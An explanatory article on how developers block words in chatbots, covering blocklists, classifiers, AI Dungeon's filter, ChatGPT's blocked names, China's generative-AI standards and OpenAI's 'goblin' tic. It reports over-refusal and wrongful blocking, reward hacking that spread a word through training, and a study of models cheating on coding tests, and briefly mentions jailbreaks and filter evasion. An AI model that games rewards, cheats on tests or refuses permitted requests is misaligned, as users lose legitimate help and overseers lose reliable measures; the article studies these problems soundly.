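# Word filters, context classifiers, and AI models that check other AI models

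## What word filters and context classifiers do, and how they go wrong

Chatbot developers often want to stop their systems from writing certain words or phrases, such as slurs or phrases repeated so often that readers tire of them. They mostly use two tools. A word filter, also called a lexical filter, is a rule that acts whenever a string of letters on a list, called a blocklist, appears, regardless of its meaning in that context. A context classifier is a trained model that scores whether a use of a word, or a whole reply, is acceptable given the surrounding text. A word filter takes very little computation and always treats the same text the same way. A context classifier takes more computation and can separate acceptable uses of a word from unacceptable ones, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

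### How a language model writes, and where a developer can step in

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word; Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude's tokens average about 3.5 English characters. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "a cup of", it might give "tea" 40% and "coffee" 35%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A 300-word reply takes several hundred steps.

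A developer can control a model's use of a word at four points: in the training data, in the written instructions, when the model chooses the next token, and in a check on the finished reply.

Filtering can start with the data used in pretraining. Anthropic describes pretraining as the stage when a model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. If the developer removes documents from that text, the model never learns the words and ideas that only those documents contained. In *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, an essay on offensive output from bots, Veale (2024) finds this approach promising because nobody then has to take out "what was never put in". He thinks such a model still needs a final check, though, since harmless words can combine into an insult.

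Training continues after pretraining. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning gives each of the model's outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Either method can change how often a word turns up, sometimes by accident. If the reward happens to favour replies containing a certain word, the model will use that word more often. Both methods adjust probabilities, so a model trained this way can in principle still produce what the training discouraged, as Veale points out, and users look for prompts ("jailbreaks") that bring it out.

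The easiest way to discourage a chatbot from using a word is through written instructions. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the user's conversation, and the developer can add a line to it that forbids the word. The model computes the probabilities of possible next words from text that includes this line, so the forbidden word becomes less likely but can still appear.

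Software that controls the choice of the next token can block a listed word by setting the probability of a token in it to zero before the choice is made. But a listed word may consist of several tokens that each also occur in innocent words, and banning one of those tokens also blocks the innocent words that contain it.

Software can check a model's finished reply without changing the model. It inspects the text before the user receives it, then releases it, withholds it or requests another. OpenAI's *How to use the moderation API*, a guide for developers, demonstrates this with a classifier that flags categories such as hate and violence, and runs the same classifier on the user's request. The classifier flags "I want to hurt them" but passes "I would kill for a cup of coffe" [sic], which a word filter with "kill" on its list would have stopped. A request for a scene from a violent film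 passes, but the classifier flags the reply. In the guide's example, the check on the request runs while the model is already writing. This saves time, but the developer also pays for replies to requests that the classifier then flags.

### Wrongful blocks and misses

A word filter or context classifier makes a wrongful block (a false positive) when it stops acceptable text, and a miss (a false negative) when it lets unwanted text through. Every wrongful block lowers precision, the share of blocked items that deserved blocking. Every miss lowers recall, the share of unwanted items that were blocked.

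A classifier usually returns a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the software blocks text. Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted text but usually blocks more acceptable text too. OpenAI advises developers to build a set of test examples from their own application and use the results to set the threshold. Wrongful blocks annoy customers and make the assistant seem less useful, while misses can do lasting damage to the business. A site for creative writing might set the threshold high and accept some misses. A word list has no threshold, so its owner adjusts it by adding words, deleting words, or changing how the matching works.

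### Scunthorpe

The oldest failure is in matching, when a filter blocks an innocent string because it contains a listed one. This is now called the Scunthorpe problem, after a town in northern England whose residents could not sign up for the internet provider AOL after it entered the British market in 1996. AOL's system rejected the town's name because its second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. Tedium (2016), an online newsletter, recounts that customer support told one resident that, for sign-in purposes, his town was now "Sconthorpe". By June 1996, a contributor to RISKS Digest, an online forum on the hazards of computing, was already citing the case as an example of "dumb string searches". Google repeated the mistake with SafeSearch, its filter for adult material. Techdirt's *Google Gets Flak For Too Stringent Parent Filter* (2004) lists PartsExchange and ArkansasExtermination.com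 among the names it caught, because both contain "sex".

A rule that matches only whole words would not have blocked Scunthorpe. But words run together in web addresses, so the same rule would also have let through many of the sites that Google meant to hide. Some developers therefore match fragments on purpose. Darius Kazemi, who builds automated Twitter accounts, wrote a filter that blocks any text containing a listed string, even inside a longer word, so it catches compounds such as "bitchslap". Veale notes that it also blocks "snigger", "homology" and "Scunthorpe". Whether such mistakes are acceptable depends on whom they affect, since a bot can discard a sentence and generate another, but a person whose address the system rejects has no other address to give.

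### Words with two senses, and insults with no listed word

Better matching doesn't help when a word has both innocent and offensive meanings. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 1995), AOL banned the word "breast" from its public areas in late 1995 and relented after several days of protest by breast cancer patients. The filter had matched the right word but had no information about which meaning the writers intended. The comedian George Carlin called such words "two-way", and his example was "prick", which is harmless when it refers to pricking a finger.

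Lists also miss much of what they are meant to catch. Spammers evade them with misspellings such as "v1agra". Kazemi's list leaves out ordinary vulgarity, so a sentence that applies a vulgar noun to a whole ethnic group can pass. Veale describes a bot that recommended *Hamlet* by saying it "only became as emotional as a woman" after reading the play, and no plausible blocklist contains any of those words.

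A longer list can reduce misses, but it can also block more harmless words. Coca-Cola accepted a very large number of wrongful blocks when it used a longer list in 2016, for a campaign in which the public wrote captions for animated images. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the company's app, which refused words including "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the refused words were offensive alone, but many could be used as part of a slur or an attack on the company.

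### Use and mention

A word list also cannot distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. People use a word when they say something with it, as in "bananas have a peel", and mention it when they talk about it or report it, as in "'bananas' has seven letters". Someone who writes that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the phrase, while someone who replies that the claim about "an experimental gene therapy" is false mentions it. Teachers, journalists, courts and victims of abuse all have to mention language they would not use.

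*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a study of natural language processing tools, compares hateful or misleading texts with replies that reject them. Across 1,826 pairs, the two texts shared a run of 3.4 words on average, so a filter that caught the original by those words would also catch the reply.

Models that take context into account can still mistake a mention of harmful language for its use. When asked whether a text used or mentioned such language, GPT-4, the best model in the test, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. The hate speech figure has a margin of error of nearly nine points either way because the sample was small. When asked whether the text was hateful or was misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9% of the rebuttals to hate speech and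 10% of the rebuttals to misinformation. These wrongful flags were more than three times as common on rebuttals that the model had also failed to recognise as mention, which suggests but does not prove that one error leads to the other. A specialised fake news classifier flagged 98% of the rebuttals, so it hardly distinguished corrections from falsehoods.

Some of the errors depended on surface features of the text, as a word list's errors would. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people and under 1% of those that defended migrants. Rebuttals of misinformation were wrongly flagged more often when they contained quotation marks, which usually show that a writer is mentioning words rather than using them.

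Gligorić and colleagues reduced the problem with better instructions. They gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction between use and mention, along with some examples, told it that mention alone does not make a text harmful, and had it reason step by step before answering. Wrongful flags fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation, while recall dropped by about two points in each case. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates may not hold for current models, but they show that a classifier can have the whole context and still wrongly flag a text because of the words it contains.

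### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any filter. A chatbot writes 100,000 replies, of which 500 are unwanted. Of the unwanted replies, 300 contain a listed word and 200 do not. Another 700 replies contain a listed word but are acceptable.

The word list alone blocks all 1,000 replies that contain the word. Of these, 300 are unwanted and 700 are fine, so precision is 30%. The list catches 300 of the 500 unwanted replies, so recall is 60%.

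Now the developer replaces the list with a classifier that checks every reply. It catches 90% of unwanted replies and wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable ones. It therefore blocks 450 of the 500 unwanted replies and about 498 of the 99,500 acceptable ones. Of the roughly 948 blocked replies, 450 are unwanted, so precision is about 47%. Wrong blocks outnumber correct ones despite the low error rate because there are 199 acceptable replies for every unwanted one.

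A cascade runs the word list first, which takes little compute, and passes only the hits to the classifier. The classifier now scores 1,000 replies instead of 100,000. It confirms 90% of the 300 unwanted hits, which is 270. Suppose it also wrongly blocks 5% of the 700 acceptable hits, which is 35. This error rate is ten times the earlier one because acceptable replies that contain a listed word are harder to classify. The cascade blocks 305 replies, 270 of them correctly, so its precision is about 89%. Its recall is 270 out of 500, or 54%.

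| Arrangement | Replies scored by classifier | Correct blocks | Wrongful blocks | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 0 | 300 | 700 | 200 | 30% | 60% |
| Classifier on every reply | 100,000 | 450 | about 498 | 50 | about 47% | 90% |
| Cascade | 1,000 | 270 | 35 | 230 | about 89% | 54% |

No improvement to the classifier can lift the cascade's recall above 60%, because the 200 unwanted replies without the listed word never reach it. The classifier that checks every reply would match the cascade's precision only if its rate of wrongful blocks fell from 0.5% to about 0.06%. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm an error does. If the unwanted word is only a verbal tic, a word that the model uses far more often than the context warrants, 230 misses do little harm and the cascade is the better choice. If each miss could injure someone,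 a developer may prefer to run the classifier on every reply and accept 498 wrongful blocks. The Deep Ignorance project used a cascade of this kind to clean a model's training data.

### Who checks the classifier

These figures assume that somebody knows which replies were unwanted, which in practice a developer has to find out. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, since people can read the blocked replies and count the mistakes. Recall is much harder. After the word list has run, 200 unwanted replies remain among the 99,000 it did not block, so a person who read 1,000 of those at random would find about two.

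A model could do that reading, and developers already use general language models as judges. In an example from OpenAI's guide, one small model, gpt-4o-mini, both writes replies and judges messages. It is instructed to check whether a message contains political content or misinformation. The model flagged "I want to hurt them", but in the same output marked both topics as absent. Stopping that message may well be right, but the developer's rule didn't cover it, and the guide doesn't comment on the output. A second model could look for such contradictions, though it might make the same mistakes as the first.

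## Word lists on live chatbots: AI Dungeon, ChatGPT and China's national standard

Some companies put word filters on live chatbots even though such filters ignore meaning. The game company Latitude added one in 2021 because its supplier gave it very little time. OpenAI appears to have used one to keep a few people's names out of ChatGPT's replies. In China, official standards for chatbots recommend a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a test that penalises a service for refusing too much.

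### AI Dungeon's rushed filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game that Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched in December 2019. The player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. The game first used a model that OpenAI had released openly, then switched in July 2020 to OpenAI's more powerful GPT-3. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

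Latitude had already tried word filters on a small scale. An optional "safe mode" removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players noticed that this improved the erotic writing, because the remaining suggestions used more analogy and euphemism. For a time in 2020, players also saw a filter that replaced "rape" with "respect" wherever it occurred. Latitude later dropped that filter.

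By early 2021, some players were using the game to write stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had revealed the stories and that it asked Latitude to act immediately, whereas Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, says that Latitude became aware of the stories and started the talks itself. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit such material. Latitude agreed with the prohibition but disliked both ways of enforcing it. It could adopt OpenAI's filters, which also excluded sex and fantasy violence, or build its own in a very short time. It built its own, believing that it might otherwise be shut down.

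Latitude turned the filter on as a test on 26 April 2021 without telling players, according to the magazine *Utah Business*. Some players saw the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", and Latitude explained the test in a blog post the next day. Latitude has since described the software only as a simple filter, but Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) calls it a blocklist and describes keyword searches of players' private stories.

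Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning. An age under 18 is a sensible clue that a story involves a child, but the filter apparently did not distinguish a person's age from an object's. Latitude later admitted that even players who understood the policy had trouble writing stories because of the false positives.

These mistakes alone might have been only a nuisance, since a player can reword a blocked sentence, but Latitude's response to flagged text made them much more serious. The first version of the filter banned accounts automatically, sometimes by mistake. Latitude's staff also read players' stories, which the company says OpenAI required, and players objected that this invaded their privacy. Some players lost their accounts over text that the model had written. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on data that included unsafe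 material. It removed that material and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe data, so the game continued to generate stories that broke the rules.

Players responded with angry memes, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. About three weeks later, Utah Business reported that the game's rating on Google's app store had fallen from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. The chat server of a new competitor, NovelAI, gained over 6,000 members in a few days. Many players used the game for sexual stories about adults, which Latitude still permitted. One player, who had found a security flaw that exposed everyone's stories, analysed 188,000 of them and told Wired that 31% contained words suggesting sexual content. His count is rough because, like the filter, it relied on words, but it indicates how much permitted material a filter looking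 for sex and ages would have to avoid blocking.

Latitude had tried to avoid using OpenAI's filter, but an OpenAI spokesperson soon told Wired that the company now had to use it. In August 2021 the two companies agreed on a compromise, according to a Latitude announcement quoted by Techdirt. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would write the reply. If the filter flagged an input by mistake, the reply would be slower, but the player could continue the story. Latitude also stopped reading players' stories that month.

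Latitude later changed its main AI supplier and narrowed the filter. Its help page *What triggers the AI filter?*, marked 2026, gives only one intended trigger, content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Another page, *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, describes the filter as "completely operated by the AI", which suggests a model rather than a word list. Latitude no longer bans players for what they write in private, single-player games. If the filter stops a story by mistake, the player can press a button to continue, according to *What are the AI Safety Settings?*.

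According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the software also generates several possible replies to each input, so that it can send another if the filter rejects one. As an invented example, if the filter wrongly rejected 5% of acceptable replies, the software generated three per turn, and the errors were independent, all three would be rejected about once in 8,000 turns. But the errors are not independent, since the replies in a story about an eight-year-old laptop will probably all mention it. Latitude says players now rarely have trouble with its filters, but its help pages give no error rates.

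### The names that stopped ChatGPT

At the end of November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". When they asked who he was, the chatbot began to answer, then deleted what it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. The conversation then ended, and the user had to open a new one (Cuthbertson, 2024, *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*).

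Users and journalists soon found more such names. The database's summary of the incident lists six:

- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor
- Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University
- Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard
- Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority
- David Faber
- David Mayer

Another report in the AI Incident Database attributes the failures to a hard-coded filter outside the model, which stops the model's output before it reaches the user. This would explain why ChatGPT could begin a normal answer and then fail to finish it. The reports are less clear about which text the filter checked. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in the user's prompt. The filter may have checked prompts as well, or the model may usually have repeated the name in its reply.

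OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer and that it had fixed the problem. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, published after the fix, reported that other names still caused an error and that OpenAI would not explain why. These reports date from the days around the fix, so they don't show whether ChatGPT still blocks the other names.

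The reason for the list is also uncertain. Brian Hood's name was probably the first on it, and his case suggests a legal motive. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, part of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers said that he was the person who reported the bribes and had never been charged with a crime. They threatened to sue for defamation. Privacy may have been the motive for some of the other names. Mind Matters, a site about natural and artificial intelligence, quotes a journalist's suggestion that each of these people might have asked for limits on online information about him. OpenAI has not confirmed either explanation.

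### Why exact matching can suit a legal risk

If the aim was to prevent another false accusation against Hood, a word filter had an advantage over a context classifier because it could block his name without any facts about the case. A classifier can detect an accusation, but it cannot determine from the text alone whether the accusation is true. It would need reliable facts about the case to block "Hood took part in the bribery" and allow "Hood reported the bribery." Another language model used as the judge might have learned the same falsehood.

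Training or written instructions would give weaker protection, since they only make the false claim less likely, and a new version of the model might bring it back. A filter outside the model keeps working when the developer replaces the model. A lawyer can also check it easily by typing the name and seeing whether the chat stops. If few users ask about the person, the filter wrongly blocks few chats.

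The filter still misses some of what it is meant to prevent. ChatGPT could repeat the accusation about "the mayor who used to work at Note Printing Australia" without naming him, and a misspelled name might also get through. Exact matching therefore works best when a company must block a specific string, such as a name that a court has ordered it not to publish. In Hood's case, the risk was a false claim about him, and his name was only a convenient sign that such a claim might follow.

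The filter also blocks true statements. A correction explaining that Hood reported the bribes would contain his name, so the filter would stop it too. Gligorić and colleagues found the same failure in tools that block replies to hate speech and misinformation. Here it harms Hood, the person the filter is supposed to protect.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. If a teacher asked ChatGPT to tidy up a class list that included a pupil called David Faber, the chat would end, even though the teacher wasn't asking about the David Faber OpenAI had in mind. Futurism reported that when one user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, the chatbot would not acknowledge it. People also speculated that OpenAI had blocked "David Mayer" because a member of ISIS had used it as an alias. Nothing in OpenAI's statements supports this, but if it were true, one person's alias would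 have prevented everyone actually called David Mayer from using their name in ChatGPT.

A cascade would block fewer replies, since a classifier could check each one that contained the name and block only those about the mayor. The teacher's list would then get through. But if the classifier mistook the mayor for a namesake, the false accusation could reach users again. A company facing a lawsuit may therefore still prefer to avoid the legal risk by blocking the name everywhere, even though this mostly harms the namesakes.

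### China's keyword lists and refusal tests

China has written keyword lists into its standards for generative AI services. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. The document supports the security assessment in China's 2023 rules for such services, according to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025) then issued a national standard based on the document. That standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

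Both texts use a list of 31 risks. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, and include subversion of the state, separatism, terrorism, violence, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen include defamation, breaches of privacy, disclosure of trade secrets and seriously inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine.

A service is supposed to have a keyword list (a "keyword library"), classification models, and banks of test questions. The two texts give the same minimum figures:

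| Component | Minimum size | What it should cover | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 17 risks: core values and discrimination | Weekly |
| Classification models | None given | All 31 risks | None given |
| Questions to test the safety of replies | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks as the keywords | Monthly |
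| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 13 topics, such as China's history and ethnic groups | Monthly in the 2025 text |

The keyword library should contain at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider can choose where to put the remaining 7,500. Weekly updates make sense because users can quickly invent new euphemisms, though neither text gives this reason.

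The classification models cover the fourteen risks that the keyword library may leave out. Few words reliably indicate that a text discloses a trade secret or gives bad medical advice. Defamation is among the fourteen, so under the Chinese texts, classifiers handle the kind of harm that OpenAI probably tried to prevent by filtering Hood's name. Both texts say that providers generally use classification models to filter training data and to assess the safety of generated content.

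While a service is running, providers must also use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users type. Under the 2024 document, a provider had to act, for example by suspending service, if a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the provider choose the number but requires it to announce the rule. A provider that treated every keyword match as an offence would repeat the mistake of Latitude's automatic bans. When a model runs on a user's own device, such as a phone, the 2025 standard requires its output to be reviewed with technologies such as keyword libraries, which need little computation and must be updated regularly when the device is online.

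### How the must-not-refuse test limits over-blocking

Both texts prohibit providers from refusing every question that touches on politics, which a provider worried about punishment could otherwise do. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy information, and answer all others.

Two tests check whether it does. The tester draws at least 300 questions at random from the bank of questions that the model must refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. The tester then draws at least 300 from the bank that it must not refuse, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

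The second bank covers topics close to the forbidden ones, including China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. A provider that blocked every question containing "Tibet" would refuse questions that call for separatism, as it must, but also a question about the height of Tibet's mountains. If its other keywords were as broad, it would soon exceed 15 wrongful refusals and fail. To pass both tests, it would need more specific phrases or a classifier that can tell a geography question from a call for separatism.

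The 5% limit still allows many wrongful refusals. In the earlier invented example, 500 of 100,000 texts were unwanted. If those texts were questions, a service that refused 95% of the unwanted ones and 5% of the acceptable ones would refuse 475 questions correctly and 4,975 wrongly, a precision of under 9%. Real services would probably do better, because most everyday questions are further from the forbidden topics than those in the test.

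Providers can also pass in other ways with models that tell users very little. They build the question banks themselves, so they can choose easy questions, and the 2024 document allows them to carry out the assessment too. The provider of a model for a specialised field can leave unrelated topics out of the must-not-refuse bank, but then has to put them in the must-refuse bank, so the model has to refuse them. The second test also counts only refusals, and a model that answers a question about Chinese history with only the official position has not refused. The 2024 document also instructs providers to guide their models towards "positive" content.

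### What the texts require and what providers do

In the 2024 document, the 10,000-keyword library size and the weekly updates are "should" provisions, which are recommendations that do not affect the overall result of an assessment. The document does require providers to have a comprehensive library that covers the 17 risks, and to update it in good time. In the 2025 standard, the figures for the library and the pass marks for the refusal tests are in an appendix marked "for reference". A commercial catalogue entry, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), classes the whole standard as recommended. Providers still have a reason to meet the figures, because the standard is meant to support the procedure for filing their services with the authorities, and officials may assess filings against it.

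Neither text shows what providers do in practice. They contain no sample keyword lists, test results or count of services that passed or failed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, says it is unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because China's AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so they know what it requires, but their involvement is not evidence that their chatbots meet it.

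## OpenAI's goblins: a word that spread through training

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in replies that had nothing to do with them. "Goblin" is not an offensive word, so no blocklist would have included it. OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to the company's own training.

The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors. Mother Jones (2026) collected examples from users, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". One such phrase is harmless and may even be charming, but users started to see such phrases repeatedly.

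### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI first investigated in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, because users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Developers often learn of a fault in a new model from a drop in a test score, but no such drop prompted this investigation. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the staff checking for verbal tics to include those words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

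A rise of 175% means that the word became 2.75 times as common. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If one reply in 10,000 contained "goblin" before, fewer than three in 10,000 did afterwards. OpenAI didn't find the rise especially alarming at the time.

A word can become more frequent without being a tic. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the subject, points out that technical terms often need repeating and recommends comparing a word's frequency with a baseline from the same genre. OpenAI compared ChatGPT before and after a launch, so a change in what users were talking about could explain part of the rise.

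After GPT-5.4 came out, users and staff noticed an even bigger increase in goblin mentions. OpenAI found that it was concentrated among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting added a system prompt that described a playful, enthusiastic mentor and included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy reply had about 78 times as many as the average reply elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if they had only reflected an internet trend.

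### The reward that favoured creatures

The Nerdy prompt explained some of the whimsy, but mentions of goblins seemed to increase with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. Its staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a system in which a language model writes and runs code), to help compare outputs that a model had produced during reinforcement learning. They compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs that contained either word.

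Outputs with these words would score higher in roughly half of the datasets by chance, even if the reward didn't favour the words. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked or how much higher the scores were, so the strength of the preference is unclear. The comparison also can't show that the word itself raised the score, because an output with "goblin" in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the same outputs again, but it doesn't describe such a test. The effect on the model is similar either way, because training also reinforces words in a high-scoring output that didn't raise its score.

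OpenAI does not say whether the faulty scorer was a language model. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post mentions none. The scorer could have been a language model given a description of the personality, or a smaller model trained on people's ratings.

Scorers of both kinds can respond to superficial features. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models trained on human preferences to score answers often learn that people rate longer answers more highly. The model in training then writes longer answers, whether or not they are more helpful or accurate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a fault involving single words, in a case where the scorer was certainly a model. Models trained to write stories using their own verdicts on those stories began to insert stray non-English tokens.

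### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in replies without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

The same proportional increase can mean very different numbers of extra mentions. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that goblin mentions tripled in both conditions, from 100 to 300 per 10,000 replies with the prompt and from 1 to 3 per 10,000 without it. The habit would have spread, though goblins would still be very rare in replies without the prompt. But there are far more of those replies, so many more users would see a goblin.

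OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then strengthened the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies happen to contain a tic, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the tic more often in rollouts, the replies it writes during training.
4. The developer uses some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to write the tic.

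Such a loop can spread a word quickly. In an invented example, a model mentions goblins in 1% of its rollouts, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring half for fine-tuning. Because the scorer prefers replies that mention goblins, 75% of them are kept, and goblins now appear in 1.5% of the fine-tuning examples. If the next model imitates those examples faithfully and the developer repeats the process, the share grows by half each round and reaches about 7.6% after five rounds. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each round's increase is small enough to overlook.

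OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as expected from the loop. It hasn't published figures showing how much of the growth came from reusing model-written text and how much directly from the reward.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later reproduced part of the spread in two small open models. They fine-tuned separate copies under 15 different system prompts, using replies that always included the word "goblin", then counted goblins under the other prompts. A copy trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many other prompts, while copies trained under some more unusual prompts mentioned them mostly under their training prompt.

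Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when not asked for another, and that this persona also influences its replies under other prompts, so the effects of training that changes it spread widely. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default before any fine-tuning. They also tested three other habits: flattery, short reasoning and cheating on coding tests. Across all four habits, the further a prompt moved the model from its default, the more the habit trained under it stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

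When Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit under a playful prompt, it mostly stayed there, with a goblin rate about 62 percentage points higher than the average under the other prompts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding, because Zhao and colleagues subtracted one rate from another, whereas OpenAI compared proportional growth. In the made-up example above, both rates triple, so the gap between them also grows.

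When the researchers first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt and then taught it again under other prompts, the gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, partly because the first stage had already put goblins everywhere. OpenAI doesn't say whether it reused Nerdy replies as examples without the Nerdy prompt. If it did, the fourth step of its loop would have had a similar effect. The experiment taught the goblin habit only through supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how far a reward alone would spread the word.

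### What OpenAI did about it

In March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. Two-thirds of the goblins were in Nerdy replies, so their use fell quickly, and OpenAI's chart of average use shows the drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. But this removed only the prompt that brought out most of the goblins and left the model unchanged. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet goblins and gremlins were more common in its replies than in GPT-5.4's.

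OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures. This stops future training from encouraging them, but doesn't change models that already have the habit or the text they have written. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

The third remedy was to filter out training data that contained creature words. This word filter applies to what the model learns from, and it can break the loop at the fourth step. OpenAI had to know which words to look for. It searched the fine-tuning data and found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

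Someone listing creatures from memory could easily have included frogs. The filter would then have caught answers about tadpoles, rainforests and fairy tales. Because most mentions of frogs were appropriate, its precision for that word would have been below 50%. A person or a model has to read the passages containing "frog" to discover this.

Words that belong on the list need the same review because they also have legitimate uses, such as "the pigeonhole principle" in mathematics and complaints about internet trolls. Matching parts of words would also recreate the Scunthorpe problem, since "controller" contains "troll" and "progress" contains "ogres". OpenAI doesn't say how its filter matched words, how many examples it removed or whether anybody checked them. Reading 100 random hits for each word would be enough to estimate the share of legitimate uses to within about ten percentage points.

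Wrongly blocking text does less harm when filtering a training set than in a live chatbot, because no user sees an error when an example is removed. But a filter that removes every example that mentions goblins also removes the appropriate uses, from which the model could have learned when to use the word.

Zhao and colleagues tested another way to contain a habit, one that OpenAI doesn't mention. During training, they penalized changes to how the model responds in a chosen reference persona. Without the penalty, the model learned to cheat in 42% to 55% of cases in their reinforcement learning experiments. With it, the model cheated in at most 0.2% of cases under every prompt they tested, and it kept its gains in accuracy. They tested the penalty on cheating, so we don't yet know whether it would contain a rewarded word equally well.

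### The instruction in Codex

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. It was too late to change the training, so OpenAI added a line to the instructions that Codex gives the model. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about language models, recorded the line on 28 April 2026. It tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other animals or creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found that the instructions contain the line twice.

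Unlike a blocklist, the line should still let Codex talk about goblins when a programmer asks it to fix the goblins in a video game. It also covers creatures that OpenAI didn't think to name. But the model that overuses the word also has to judge when it is relevant, and OpenAI describes no separate classifier that checks the result. Gizmodo's writer thought that GPT-5.5 was using "goblin" like "thingy", to mean whatever it was discussing. A model that has learned this use might treat the word as relevant to almost anything.

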